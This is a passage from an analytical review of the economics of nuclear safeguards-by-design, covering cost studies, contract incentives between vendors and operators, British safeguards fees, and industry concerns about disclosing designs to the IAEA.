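|---|---|---|---|
| Whole final cost, as Nelson and colleagues calculate it | $1,980 million | $1,443 million | $14.4 million |
| Overrun only | $980 million | $714 million | $7.1 million |
| Design changes at 21.5% of the budget | $215 million | $157 million | $1.6 million |
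| Design changes at 2.1% of the budget | $21 million | $15 million | $0.15 million |

Even if the 1% is accepted, the results differ by a factor of almost a hundred, and the team offers no measurement to support the 1%. The word "avoidable" also implies that early planning would prevent every security-related change, but Posiva's experience suggests that some changes happen anyway. However, the $14 million excludes the cost of the engineering and construction work needed to repair a defect, so a badly run project could lose more than the lower rows suggest.

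Nelson and colleagues also provide a model that a reactor vendor can fill in for itself. It is a spreadsheet that calculates net present value, the sum of all future gains and costs after discounting:

NPV = Σ *R*ₜ / (1 + *i*)ᵗ

where *R*ₜ is the net cash flow in year *t* and *i* is the discount rate. A positive result means that the programme is worth its cost. The vendor enters what it would spend on setting up a security-by-design programme, keeping its documents current, extra labour and software. Against this it enters the rework it expects to avoid, and the gains from selling reactors earlier and selling more of them.

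Two of the three gains are therefore sales forecasts. A vendor that assumes even one extra reactor sale could easily get a positive result, whatever its other inputs. Nelson and colleagues expect the inputs for new reactors to come from expert judgement rather than data, and ask analysts to record and justify every assumption. They also write that the benefits of security-by-design are "not fully quantified".

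Their prices for individual items are better supported because they come from interviews with current and former security managers and operators. A guard post costs about $500,000, and installing or replacing a bullet-resistant enclosure can cost up to $2.6 million. Security costs $22 million to $27 million a year at a plant with one reactor and $25 million to $35 million at a plant with two. The second reactor adds little because the guards protect much the same area. For the same reason, security costs do not fall much when a reactor is small, and Nelson and colleagues think that a single guard could eliminate a microreactor's profit.

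A layout that removes one guard post saves the cost of the five people needed to staff it around the clock, roughly $450,000 a year by a separate national-laboratory estimate. Over 20 years, the longest period the Oak Ridge spreadsheet covers, that saving is worth about $4.8 million today at a discount rate of 7%. At 25%, the top of the range the Oak Ridge team expects companies to use, it is worth about $1.8 million.

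The $450,000 comes from *Security by Design Economics Analysis for Advanced Reactors and Small Modular Reactors* (Middleton, Reyes and colleagues, 2021), a joint study by Sandia, Idaho and Oak Ridge national laboratories. The study compared 70 ways of protecting a hypothetical small plant, combining five packages of fences and sensors with 14 sizes of guard force. For each combination, software estimated the chance that guards would intercept attackers in time, and a second model then calculated the net present value of the whole plant.

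The team used a 90% chance of interception as an indicative minimum. The cheapest arrangement above that minimum had an inner fence, badge readers, X-ray machines and door switches, with two guards always on site. Its chance of interception was 93%, and the plant's net present value was $367.9 million. Adding guards brought no improvement until there were six, when the plant was worth $343.8 million, or $24.1 million less. The most elaborate package included about $27.5 million of vibration cables, alarms and lights, whereas all the equipment in the preferred one costs about $1.6 million. Middleton and colleagues concluded that the extra equipment was not worth buying.

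These figures assume that the owner can finance the plant at 5%. When the team instead assumed 8% on loans and 12% on shareholders' money, the net present value was negative for all 70 arrangements. The negative values reflect the economics of the reactor more than its security, because the calculation covers everything the plant earns and spends. Only the differences between arrangements reflect security, and the team's numbers for those are also hypothetical. The team simulated the attack at a site with four 49-megawatt reactors but modeled the costs of a 100-megawatt plant.

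A more important limitation for safeguards-by-design is that Middleton and colleagues compared finished arrangements with one another, not the cost of building an arrangement early with the cost of fitting it late. Their $24.1 million is therefore the benefit of choosing a sensible guard force, and an owner could capture much of it by making the same choice at any time before hiring the guards.

In another argument from Oak Ridge, Nelson and colleagues compare security-by-design to Six Sigma, a method of reducing defects in manufacturing, and cite reported savings of $2 billion to $15 billion at General Electric and DuPont. They concede that Six Sigma applies mainly to mass production, which is a serious limitation for plants built a few at a time. In *Driving Economics and Reducing Risks*, a later report, Nelson, Reed and colleagues claim that a modest early investment can bring substantial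 long-term returns, but the abstract gives no figures for either.

These amounts should not be applied to IAEA safeguards. Labour accounts for more than 60% of physical security spending at American plants, according to Middleton and colleagues, so a design that eliminates a guard post saves several salaries every year. IAEA inspectors are not on the plant's payroll and visit a power reactor only occasionally, so better safeguards design saves much less. Safeguards studies can still use the same method, which is to compare the costs of several arrangements and then change the financing assumptions to see whether the ranking stays the same.

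### Who paid, and what a fair comparison would need

Much of this work comes from organisations that were already promoting early planning. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which launched the American safeguards-by-design effort, funded the 70-arrangement security study through its international nuclear security office. A Department of Energy office sponsored Ehinger and Johnson's longer Rokkasho report, and the department's laboratories produced the business-case studies. In Europe, two regulators that want the practice to spread produced the white paper.

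That does not make the findings wrong. Middleton and colleagues advised against buying more security equipment, which does not suggest a sales motive. The effect of sponsorship is easier to see in the choice of questions. Judging by their stated aims, the funders wanted lessons from difficult projects and arguments for starting sooner. None of the published project studies was designed to find plants where late safeguards work was cheap.

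Commercial secrecy is another obstacle. The laboratories had access to detailed security costs for American plants through an industry group, but Middleton and colleagues could publish only percentages because the dollar amounts were proprietary. Vendors and operators probably hold comparable records for safeguards, since large projects track design changes and their costs, but outsiders rarely see these records.

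None of these studies comes close to a controlled experiment, which is impossible with nuclear plants because there are few of them, companies build them years apart, and the IAEA tailors its measures to each country. The nearest practical substitute would be to compare sites where one vendor builds the same standard reactor for different customers, with safeguards planning starting early at some sites and late at others. For each design change that arose from safeguards, the vendor would record the engineering hours, the construction cost and any days lost on the critical path. It would also have to count unused provisions and replanning, or the early sites would look cheaper than they were. The sites would still differ in regulators and contractors, so comparing a handful of reactors might reveal a large effect but would probably miss a small one.

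Safety planning offers a precedent for testing safeguards-by-design on real projects. After several large projects ran late and over budget in the mid-2000s, the US Department of Energy published a standard in 2008 for bringing safety into design from the start. According to Hebditch and colleagues, it ran pilot studies of the standard at major sites, including Oak Ridge, Idaho and Hanford. Participants at the Vienna workshop welcomed safety as a model for safeguards. The pilots tested how to apply the standard and were not designed to measure savings, but a safeguards pilot could do both if the companies involved agreed to share their cost data. In 2021, Middleton and colleagues proposed a similar trial for security, in which they would work with a reactor vendor to price protective features in the vendor's own design.

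## Who pays for safeguards features and who gains from them

Even if a pilot project showed that planning for safeguards early saves a lot of money, a vendor might still leave a camera mount out of its drawings, because the company that pays for an early safeguards feature often receives little of the later savings.

The vendor's engineers do the design work. The operator buys the floor space, power supply and wall penetrations as part of the plant. The IAEA supplies, runs and maintains its own instruments, while the operator does the same for the accounting equipment that national rules require. Once the plant is running, the operator's staff take inventory, keep records and support inspections, sometimes while production slows or stops. In their 2010 report, Bjornard and colleagues describe the operator's share as part of the "cost of doing business" for a nuclear plant.

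| Item | Who usually pays | Who saves when early planning works |
|---|---|---|
| Design hours | Vendor, which may recover them in its price | Operator, and the vendor if it would have had to redo drawings at its own expense |
| Space, power and penetrations | Operator | Operator, through fewer retrofits |
| IAEA instruments | IAEA | IAEA, if the layout needs fewer cameras or measurement points |
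| Staff time for accounts and inspections | Operator | Operator |
| Interrupted operations | Operator | Operator |
| Inspector days | IAEA | IAEA, and the operator whose staff support the visits |
| National oversight | Taxpayers or operators, depending on the country | Whoever pays for it |

The participants in the 2008 Vienna workshop drew up their own list of expected benefits, and it offers the vendor little. It mentions the designer and builder once, in the hope that better guidelines would let them build a compliant plant with little disruption. Several of the other benefits, such as easier maintenance and fewer interruptions, concern running the plant. A vendor could deliver what industry expected in 2010, a better plant that saves the operator money, and earn nothing from it.

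### The finance clause

Under paragraph 15 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, the agency and a member state each pay the expenses of carrying out their own responsibilities. If a specific IAEA request causes extraordinary expenses for the state or a company under its jurisdiction, the agency reimburses them, provided it agreed in advance to do so. The agency also pays for any additional measuring or sampling that its inspectors request. A state that has not joined the IAEA must reimburse the agency's safeguards expenses in full.

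The IAEA buys the camera above the spent fuel pond, and the state's side normally pays for the hole and the power supply. A late retrofit might count as an extraordinary expense, a term that the model agreement does not define, but the operator can recover the money only if the IAEA promised beforehand to reimburse it. An operator that chooses a more convenient layout on its own initiative has no claim, even if the layout saves inspector days for decades, because the IAEA made no specific request.

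The clause also lets each state decide how to divide its expenses with its operators. Bjornard and colleagues write that operators typically bear the costs and that some states may reimburse them, but give no examples. Finland and Canada recover the cost of national safeguards regulation from operators, according to *Nuclear Safeguards Fees Regulations* (2021), a policy paper from BEIS, then the British business department. The United Kingdom has done the same since 2022.

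### Savings that the operator has no reason to count

Life-cycle cost analysis is supposed to show when a design feature is cheaper than years of inspection work. Bjornard and colleagues conclude that it works for safeguards only if the operator includes the IAEA's costs. They add that "at present there is no motivation to do so" and that the problem needs further examination, but they propose no remedy.

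In an invented example, a more open storage layout adds 1 million to the cost of a plant. It saves the operator 20,000 a year in staff time and the IAEA 60,000 a year in inspector days and equipment. Over 50 years, at a discount rate of 5%, the operator's savings have a present value of about 0.37 million and the IAEA's about 1.1 million. Together, these savings exceed the cost of the layout by almost half, but the operator compares only its own 0.37 million with the 1 million cost and chooses the cheaper building.

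The operator would make the right choice without help if it received most of the savings. It does with some features, such as an instrument that works unattended and sends its data off-site, which can save the IAEA a visit and the operator the work of hosting it. But when a feature mainly reduces the number of cameras or measurement points, the savings go to the IAEA, so the operator may need help to choose well.

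An operator that wanted a detailed estimate of the IAEA's costs would need figures from the agency, which knows what its inspection activities currently cost, as Bjornard and colleagues note. Saving an inspector day would not necessarily free up money that could be returned to the operator. The IAEA may have more limited resources for each plant than a national inspectorate, according to Hebditch and colleagues, so it would probably use the day at another site. That would benefit every state that relies on IAEA inspections, and the operator that paid for the layout would gain no more than anyone else.

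The agency could in principle contribute to the cost of a layout by making a specific request and agreeing in advance to pay. It would have to commit the money during design, for a plant that might never be finished, and the savings would be spread over half a century. A state could contribute instead, or it could charge operators for inspection work, which would give them a reason to reduce it.

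### Why sharing instruments is difficult

Instruments seem to be the easiest cost for operators and the IAEA to share. An operator measures the liquid in a tank to run its process, and the IAEA measures the same liquid to check the operator's nuclear material accounts, so one detector could serve both. Bjornard and colleagues accept that joint-use equipment could be more economical, but they note that an internal policy of the IAEA's safeguards department restricts its use.

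The operator measures the material, and the state authority sends the result to the IAEA as part of the state's declaration, which the IAEA then checks. If the IAEA's own figure comes from the same detector, someone who falsifies the calibration changes both figures by the same amount, so the two still agree even though both are wrong. Participants in the Vienna workshop therefore wanted the operator and the IAEA each to be able to compare the accounting records with the material actually present, without relying on the other.

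If the IAEA shares a detector with the operator, it has to protect the reading from the point of measurement onwards. It can seal the housing, run the cable through a tamper-protected route, split the signal before it reaches the operator's equipment and authenticate the data to confirm that nobody has altered or replaced them. It also needs its own way of checking the calibration. These measures cost money and restrict the operator, whose technicians can no longer open a faulty instrument whenever they like.

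Suppose that two separate instruments would cost 0.5 million each, while a shared one would cost 0.5 million plus 0.3 million for protection. Sharing would then save 0.2 million. If protection cost 0.5 million, sharing would save nothing, and both sides would have given up their backup. These invented figures illustrate why Bjornard and colleagues list joint use as a possible saving only if the parties solve the authentication problem. The saving also depends on timing. A protected cable route and a sealed junction box are much easier to add to a drawing than to a finished plant, so an operator that leaves the question until construction will probably pay to accommodate a second instrument.

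### Dividing the worked example between vendor and operator

In the earlier invented example, providing the camera mount and its penetration early costs 0.3 million. Leaving them out brings a 50% chance of a bill of 8 million later, 3 million of it for the retrofit. Acting early therefore saves the project as a whole 3.7 million on average.

Now suppose that the vendor would have to pay the 0.3 million but would bear only 5% of the late bill. It expects to avoid 5% of 4 million, or 0.2 million, so it would lose 0.1 million by acting early, and it declines. The operator would have gained 3.8 million and may never learn that the vendor considered acting early.

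In general, a vendor gains from early provision when

*e* × *E* < *s* × *p* × (*R* + *D*)

where *e* is the vendor's share of the early cost, *s* is its share of the late bill, and the other letters are those of the project-level formula. A vendor that pays the whole early cost needs to bear at least 7.5% of the late bill before it breaks even. The contract largely decides both shares.

| Arrangement (invented numbers, in millions) | Vendor's expected gain from early provision | Operator's expected gain |
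|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays for early provision and bears 5% of the late bill | −0.1 | 3.8 |
| Operator pays for early provision and vendor bears 5% of the late bill | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| Cost-reimbursable contract | 0 | 3.7 |
| Fixed price, with safeguards in the specification | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Fixed price, with safeguards missing from the specification | −0.45 | 4.15 |

The two gains always add up to 3.7 million, because the contract changes only how the parties divide the saving. Under a cost-reimbursable contract, the operator pays the vendor's actual costs plus a fee. The vendor neither gains nor loses by providing for the camera, so it will do so if the operator asks, but an operator new to nuclear power may not know to ask.

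Under a fixed-price contract, the vendor delivers an agreed plant for an agreed sum and absorbs its own overruns. Who pays for a safeguards retrofit then depends on the bid specification, which sets out what competing vendors' prices must cover. If the specification includes safeguards provisions, the vendor has to pay for the retrofit. Assuming, as the table does, that it also owes 1 million in damages for the delay, the vendor would bear half of the late bill and have a strong reason to reserve the space and the penetration early. Its competitors have to include the same provisions, so none can undercut it by leaving them out.

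If the specification omits safeguards, the same fixed price instead rewards the vendor for leaving the feature out, even if nobody at the company plans it that way. The IAEA's request becomes a change to the agreed plant, and the operator has to pay extra for it. With a 10% margin on the 3 million retrofit, the vendor earns 0.3 million if the request comes.

An operator can therefore do a great deal for safeguards by adding a few lines to its bid specification. Bjornard and colleagues' minimum list would supply most of them. This works only when the vendor already has a customer, and vendors often develop a standard design before they have one.

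These numbers also make the problem look easier to fix by contract than it is, because they come from the starting case in the earlier example, which is the most favourable one. Without the delay, with the bill due in eight years and an even chance of a good fit, the project saves less than 0.2 million by acting early. A vendor paying the whole early cost would have to bear about 63% of the late bill to break even. But 0.3 million is tiny compared with the price of a reactor, and a vendor might include the feature just because a customer's engineer asked for it.

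### Plants that the IAEA may never select

In the United States, even an operator that bore every cost itself could have good reason to wait before adding safeguards features, because the IAEA inspects only the plants it selects from a list the country provides, and in 2009 it was safeguarding no commercial plants there. Bjornard and colleagues report that nuclear-weapon states list all civil plants except those involved in national defence work. A state can add a new plant once the pre-conceptual stage ends, but inspectors start checking the design only after the agency has selected the plant.

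The chance of needing an IAEA feature is therefore very low. Suppose it is 2% for the camera mount and penetration. The expected cost of adding them late is then 2% of 8 million, or 0.16 million, which is less than the 0.3 million cost of providing for them early. The project loses 0.14 million by acting early, and no contract can turn that loss into a gain for everyone. Early provision would break even if the chance were 3.75%. A cheaper provision could still be worthwhile. Spare conduit and a clear stretch of wall might cost 0.1 million, which would leave the project slightly better off.

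American plants still have to satisfy national rules on material accounting and physical protection, so regardless of what the IAEA does, they need measuring points and storage that staff can check. The calculation applies only to what the IAEA would need beyond these.

Public money can make up for the missing commercial incentive. In their 2010 report, Bjornard and colleagues urged the US government to keep supporting a trial of safeguards-by-design in the Next Generation Nuclear Plant until the end of preliminary design. The plant was a gas-cooled reactor project led by the Department of Energy with industrial partners. They expected companies to develop their own approaches if cost savings or formal requirements gave them a motive. IAEA safeguards seem unlikely to provide such a motive for a reactor sold only in the United States.

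The prospect of exports can make early provision worthwhile, because most customers abroad are in countries where IAEA safeguards are compulsory. Suppose that a vendor will build one American plant and may sell a second to such a country, where the chance of needing the feature is again 50%. Providing for the feature in the standard design costs 0.3 million for each plant built. The expected cost of adding it late is 0.16 million for the American plant and, if the sale goes through, 4 million for the foreign one. Early provision therefore has the lower expected cost if the chance of the sale exceeds about 3.8%.

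That figure assumes that the vendor would otherwise build the foreign plant from unchanged American drawings, but it could revise them when the order arrives, before construction starts. If revising the standard design and providing the feature cost 1 million at that point, early provision in both plants would be worthwhile only if the chance of an export sale exceeded 20%. That is still a modest threshold for a company that is serious about foreign sales, and it would be lower if the safety regulator had to review the design again, because the revision could then cost much more.

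These are gains for the projects as a whole. A vendor that pays for the provision and bears 5% of late bills loses money by acting early, however likely the export sale is. Exports change the vendor's own calculation when foreign customers put safeguards in their bid specifications, because the vendor may then lose the order if it leaves them out. If the order would bring a profit of 50 million, each added percentage point in the chance of winning it is worth 0.5 million. This argument depends on evidence that customers actually ask for safeguards, because a hopeful sales forecast can justify almost any spending, as with the Oak Ridge spreadsheet for security-by-design.

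### What British operators pay

When Britain left Euratom, the European atomic energy body whose inspectors had covered British plants, it had to work out the cost of national safeguards. Although Britain is a nuclear-weapon state, its government wanted a domestic system as thorough as Euratom's, with checks at more sites than its agreement with the IAEA required. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which already regulated safety and security, took on the work.

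BEIS's impact assessment, *Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2018), estimated ONR's running costs for safeguards at £8.6 million to £9.5 million a year. The upper figure was about what Euratom spent on British safeguards, and the lower one assumed that ONR could save 10% by sharing overheads with its other work. Britain had been contributing only about £5 million a year to Euratom's safeguards budget, so by these estimates it had been paying roughly half the cost of the service.

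The operators, by contrast, expected to pay an extra £60,000 to £100,000 a year in total to write and follow a new accountancy and control plan. Switching to the new system would cost them a one-off £0.5 million to £0.8 million, compared with about £12 million for ONR. The operators' figures come from companies that accounted for about 80% of British safeguards activity, and BEIS scaled them up to cover the rest.

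The assessment measured only the change from Euratom's system, so its estimate of operators' costs leaves out the accounting staff they already employed and the time they already spent on inspections. BEIS also warned that new safeguards equipment might bring costs it had not estimated. Early planning is supposed to reduce those costs, so the assessment is much more useful for understanding who pays for oversight than for estimating what good design would save.

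In 2018, BEIS assumed that taxpayers would keep paying for safeguards regulation, although industry fees already covered 97% of ONR's operating costs. The government announced in December 2020 that operators would pay from April 2022. The accompanying assessment, BEIS's *The Draft Nuclear Safeguards Fees Regulations 20XX* (2020), estimated the cost at £123 million over ten years, including a 20% allowance for optimism bias. It divided the total among operators according to the effort ONR expected to spend on each.

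| Operator or site | Main activity | Estimated cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Sellafield (state-owned) | Former reprocessing site, nuclear material stores | £59 million |
| Capenhurst | Uranium enrichment | £26 million |
| EDF | Nuclear power stations | £9 million |
| Springfields | Fuel manufacture | £9 million |
| Dounreay (state-owned) | Former reactor research site | £9 million |
| Magnox (state-owned) | Closed power stations | £6 million |
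| Small holders | Various | £6 million |

EDF, which ran all of Britain's operating nuclear power stations, accounted for only about 7% of the total. This fits the general rule that fuel assemblies are easier to verify than loose material, and suggests that a feature that reduces inspection work is worth more at an enrichment plant than at a reactor. The state-owned companies would pay £74 million of the £123 million, so most of the money would move between parts of the public sector.

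BEIS reported in 2021 that those who would have to pay objected, arguing that the state should pay because safeguards fulfil its obligations under international agreements. Some also thought the estimated costs looked high, since ONR should have gained efficiency by regulating safety, security and safeguards together. The government replied that the industry could not exist without regulation and already paid for safety and security regulation. But it raised its own contribution from £0.8 million to £1.4 million a year, to cover small holders and some of the reporting under Britain's international agreements. Operators have been liable for the rest since 1 April 2022, and ONR says it recovers both its operating costs and the costs that others pass on to it.

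The decision to charge mattered far more to existing operators than the new accountancy rules did. ONR's estimated costs for 2022/23 were £10.9 million, over a hundred times the yearly burden on operators that BEIS had forecast in 2018.

Charging also gives operators some of the motive that Bjornard and colleagues found missing. BEIS based its estimate on a rate of £980 per day of an ONR employee's work and planned to charge more to operators that needed more direct attention. At that rate, a layout that saved 20 days of ONR work a year would save the operator up to £19,600, though part of the fee covers overheads that would not fall in proportion. The estimate includes ONR's work in supporting IAEA inspections but not the IAEA's own costs, so operators would still not take those into account. BEIS also noted that a company newly subject to the rules might avoid drawing attention to itself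 if it expected a bill.

The operator pays the fee after the plant is built, and the vendor never pays it. The fee can influence the design only if the operator anticipates it and writes a requirement for safeguards features into the contract.

The government has since moved to amend the rules. Its consultation response, *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 and the Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations* (2026), added charges for a few more ONR tasks, such as handling a change in a plant's type. The government expected these charges to be minimal because the tasks would be rare. A House of Commons committee has approved the amendments, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief, a site that republishes parliamentary records. The government had aimed to bring them into force from July. It also promised to review the fees during 2026, which could show how what operators have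 paid compares with the 2020 forecast.

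## Why vendors and operators resist early disclosure and added requirements

Charging operators for inspection work may give them a reason to plan ahead, but companies have concerns besides cost. An operator that consults the IAEA early has to hand over information about an unfinished plant, needs someone who can explain inspection to the engineers, and may design around advice that the agency later changes. Most of the evidence about these obstacles comes from regulators and government laboratories that want companies to adopt safeguards-by-design, rather than from the companies themselves.

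### Commercial secrets in an unlicensed design

A young reactor company's most valuable property may be a design that no regulator has licensed. An early safeguards review concentrates on the parts of that design the company most wants to protect. The IAEA already knows how to inspect an ordinary light water reactor, so the useful questions are about what is new, such as the fuel or the refuelling method.

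Bari, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Overview of the Facility Safeguardability Analysis (FSA) Process*, built a questionnaire for designers around such differences, with funding from the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). One question asks whether commercial or security sensitivities would keep inspectors from seeing equipment or information. A yes indicates a safeguards problem as well as a business one, because inspectors cannot confirm that the operator uses a machine as declared without examining it.

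Concerns about proprietary information have helped delay at least one project. In 2012, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tried the questionnaire on a small reactor designed by NuScale Power, an American company. *Trial Application of the Facility Safeguardability Assessment Process to the NuScale SMR* (Coles, Hockert and colleagues, 2012) reports that problems over time, funding and potentially proprietary information delayed the work. It does not state how long the delays lasted or how much of them was due to proprietary information. The delays occurred even though NuScale cooperated by commenting on the method and checking the final report for proprietary information.

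The IAEA's model agreement requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial secrets that it learns through safeguards. A state can also ask the agency to examine particularly sensitive design information on the state's own premises, so that no copy goes to Vienna. But these protections come from an agreement between the IAEA and a state, so a vendor that approaches the agency before finding a customer may have no host state to invoke them.

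### Security details and foreign inspectors

An operator may not be free to share security details even if it wants to. Hebditch and colleagues write that only people with a need to know may see the security arrangements at sites holding large quantities of nuclear material. IAEA inspectors are foreign nationals at most of the plants they visit.

Hebditch's group gives the hypothetical example of video feeds that cover entrances and storage areas. Guards and safeguards inspectors could share the feeds, but several agencies would then see how the operator controls access, and the operator would worry about who was watching. The group adds that safety information causes less trouble because safety regulators are usually national.

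They also point out that many of these concerns already existed when projects dealt with safeguards late. In a non-nuclear-weapon state, inspectors will eventually see much of the plant anyway, so early planning mainly brings the disclosure forward. In the United States, the IAEA may never select a given plant, so an operator that waits may avoid disclosure altogether, and reluctance on security grounds makes more sense.

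According to Hebditch and colleagues, the parties can generally reach a satisfactory compromise in which the operator limits the information to people who need it, controls how they handle it and has them sign undertakings. The review cites no project in which this worked or failed. Fewer people learn a given detail under the compromise, but they still see it in full, so the compromise would not help where national law forbids any foreigner to see it.

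### Safeguards knowledge that stays in the fuel team

The Finnish and Belgian regulators, STUK and FANC, describe an obstacle inside the operator's organisation. The people responsible for safeguards often have nuclear material management as their main job, and at a power plant they may belong to the fuel team. That suits an operating plant, because the fuel team already counts the assemblies and keeps the records. But other departments choose the cable routes and approve modifications, and the fuel team may not be involved.

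STUK and FANC also find that managers often have a limited understanding of safeguards, both at operating plants and on new projects. They base this on their experience as regulators and give no survey or count. If they are right, some of what looks like resistance is a failure of communication. For example, a design might lack a camera mount because the person who knows that inspectors need it never meets the person drawing the wall, even though nobody has refused to include it.

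One recommendation is that operators train staff before making final design decisions and write safeguards into their management procedures. Operators could also sort planned modifications by their likely effect on safeguards and raise the important ones with the authorities. The training and procedures take staff time but require no disclosure to outsiders, so they are an easier first step than sending drawings to the IAEA.

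Vendors have a similar gap. Coles and colleagues concluded that designers would need training in safeguards terms to complete the questionnaire. They also found the IAEA's 1998 guidance for water-cooled reactors extremely useful but awkward, because the relevant points were scattered across several sections and often were not worded as requirements. Mayhew (2024), in *Safeguards by Design and Advanced Reactors*, writes that how to apply safeguards-by-design to specific types of plant is still poorly understood. A company may therefore accept the principle and still not know how to apply it to its own design.

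### Why operators deliver design information late

STUK and FANC have found that operators usually send the design information in one delivery close to the deadline when no national rule or regulator prompts them to start early. That deadline can fall only months before the plant starts operating. The regulators consider this reasonable from the point of view of an operator that knows little about safeguards, because it can look economical in the short term.

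An operator that waits for finished drawings can fill in the safeguards questionnaire once, while one that starts early has to describe a design that is still changing, answer questions about it and send revisions. The fuel team, which may have to do this work, gains nothing from the extra rounds, and another department will probably pay for any later retrofit.

Even a small cut in the chance of a retrofit can justify early delivery. Suppose, as an invented example, that one late questionnaire takes 200 hours of staff time, while an early version and its revisions take 500. At 100 an hour, the extra work costs 30,000. In the earlier worked example, leaving out a camera mount and its cable penetration could lead to a bill of 8 million. Early delivery would pay for itself by cutting the chance of that bill by about 0.4 percentage points. If the retrofit causes no delay and falls due in eight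 years, the bill has a present value of 1.9 million, and the chance would have to fall by about 1.6 points.

An operator that considered the cost of a possible retrofit would therefore usually submit design information early. This supports the regulators' explanation that operators submit it late because of weak awareness, not because they have carefully compared the costs. But the saving depends on the IAEA using the extra time. At Rokkasho, the agency had the preliminary design very early but still could not specify its requirements in detail.

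### The fear of more requirements and a longer schedule

In 2009, four companies working in a Department of Energy fuel cycle programme commented on the American laboratories' first framework for safeguards-by-design. They were Areva, BWXT, Energy Solutions and JNFL, which operates Rokkasho. Bjornard and colleagues, who were promoting the process, summarised these comments along with other reactions from the time. They report strong support for the idea, subject to some concerns. The companies' main concern, and their condition for cooperating, was that the process must be voluntary and must benefit all the key parties.

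The safeguards-by-design process gave vendors and operators some reason to worry. Hebditch and colleagues report that the version for the Department of Energy's own projects contained about 55 safeguards design activities, and they compare its complexity to that of the department's safety process. A more general version, also meant for commercial plants, had about eight main activities in each of the planning, design and construction phases. It allowed for hold points, where the project waits until the owner or another party approves the design approach.

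These counts do not measure added work, since a project would have to do some of the activities anyway. The hold points are a more serious concern for the schedule. If an outside body must approve a stage and replies a month late, the project may lose a month even though its own engineers finished on time.

The Safeguards Effectiveness Report that Bjornard and colleagues propose would give companies another document to prepare and more information to disclose. They think a company could compile it from documents it already produces, and they see the main benefit as having all the safeguards information in one place for the operator, national regulator and IAEA to review. But the report would also cover physical protection, and operators would be especially reluctant to circulate a document that combines the plant's layout, safeguards and defences. Physical protection could go in a separate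 volume that only the national regulator receives, though this would be somewhat less convenient.

### Designing to an unfinished requirement

Companies also complain about the IAEA's timing. They want the safeguards approach and the facility attachment settled by the end of preliminary design. Bjornard and colleagues note that this goes further than the Vienna workshop had considered. At a large plant with a new process, the vendor may have to freeze its design while both documents are still changing.

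The agency has several reasons why it cannot simply promise an earlier date, though they appear mostly in American descriptions of its procedures and not in a direct reply to industry:

- The IAEA bases its approach partly on the results of checking the design. Some of those checks take place during construction.
- A new process may need new instruments, and nobody knows how well they will measure the material until the plant has run tests with it.
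- Before a customer chooses a site, the agency can review a standard design only as a type of plant. Bari and colleagues explain that it considers factors specific to the state once there is one.
- The vendor may change the design itself. STUK and FANC warn that a layout altered for safety or security reasons can make an earlier safeguards solution unusable.

An early commitment would have to bind both the IAEA and the vendor. The IAEA could settle its safeguards approach for a particular layout only if the vendor stopped changing that layout, and the vendor cannot promise that until the safety regulator has finished reviewing it.

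Industry also wants flexibility, which partly conflicts with its wish for early certainty. At the Vienna workshop, its representatives asked for requirements flexible enough to let designers propose their own solutions, whereas Bjornard and colleagues describe the IAEA's criteria as largely prescriptive. A prescriptive rule, such as one requiring a camera with a clear view of the spent fuel pond, restricts the designer but is easy to check on a drawing. A performance rule, such as one requiring detection of a missing assembly within three months, allows more freedom, but the designer may not know whether a solution is good enough until the IAEA has evaluated it. Bari and colleagues make clear that the IAEA makes the final decision.

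The complaint has continued since the early American effort. In *Reactor Designer Lessons Learned on the Approach to Safeguards by Design*, an outline for an IAEA conference, Levy gives the view from Westinghouse, an established reactor vendor now developing small modular reactors. She writes that regulations and policies either do not mention safeguards measures or specify them when a company deploys the reactor, rather than during design. The detailed requirements depend on the site, the design and the country, but the company needs standard safeguards systems for all of them.

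Canada's experience suggests that this will be difficult. In *Canada's Experience with Safeguards-By-Design (SBD) for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)*, Kanasewich describes how the Canadian regulator and the IAEA introduced an equipment-based approach to monitoring spent fuel transfers at 19 CANDU reactors. Her account is a reason not to assume too much from a shared reactor type. A vendor selling one small reactor design in several countries could expect at least as much variation.

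### Showing the design to a government first

American vendors can get an opinion on their design before the IAEA sees it. *Safeguards by design - industry engagement for new uranium enrichment facilities in the United States*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the US nuclear regulator and the Department of Energy, describes an earlier effort by officials to interest enrichment companies in safeguards-by-design.

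NNSA's *International Nuclear Safeguards*, a web page for industry, describes the current procedure. During conceptual design, the vendor talks to NNSA's specialists, who may assess the design, point out problems and suggest fixes, usually under a non-disclosure agreement. During basic design, NNSA and the vendor contact the IAEA together so that it can start work on a safeguards approach. The state where the plant will be built later gives the IAEA formal design information in confidence.

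In this procedure, the vendor still reveals its design, but at first only to its own government. It can correct embarrassing weaknesses before foreign officials see them, and learn which details the IAEA will need and which it can leave out. The IAEA receives a better-prepared proposal.

NNSA's specialists cannot commit the IAEA, however, so a vendor may follow their advice and still face a different request from the agency. According to the web page, NNSA offers the service only to American industry and wants to help American companies sell their designs worldwide. Its sympathy for these vendors should encourage them to take part, but it also means that NNSA is not a neutral reviewer.

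### A self-assessment, tried on the NuScale design

The questionnaire by Bari and colleagues lets a vendor start assessing its design without telling anyone. The design team compares its plant with a similar one for which the IAEA already has a safeguards approach. The four main questions are whether the differences could open new routes for diverting material, make it harder to verify the design, make it harder to confirm that nobody has diverted material, or make it easier to misuse the plant or hide the misuse.

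When the team finds a difference that matters, it can change the design so that the established approach still works. Otherwise it raises the difference with the state authority and the IAEA, which requires disclosing the feature. A vendor that goes through the questionnaire privately will at least know which secrets it needs to discuss.

In the NuScale trial, Coles and colleagues compared the company's plant with a typical 1,000-megawatt pressurised water reactor, the most common kind of light water reactor. NuScale's 2012 design had up to 12 reactor modules of 45 megawatts each. The operator would refuel each module every two years, so a 12-module plant would refuel one every two months on average.

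The team found four main difficulties for inspectors:

- There would be no time in normal operation when they could reach all the fuel, whereas at an ordinary reactor they can do their yearly check during a shutdown.
- The operator might refuel a module between taking its own inventory and the inspectors' check.
- Staff would move whole modules through water to a shared refuelling pool, and inspectors would have to keep track of them.
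- The fuel assemblies are about half the usual height, so the operator could stack spent fuel in two layers, with the upper layer blocking access to the lower one.

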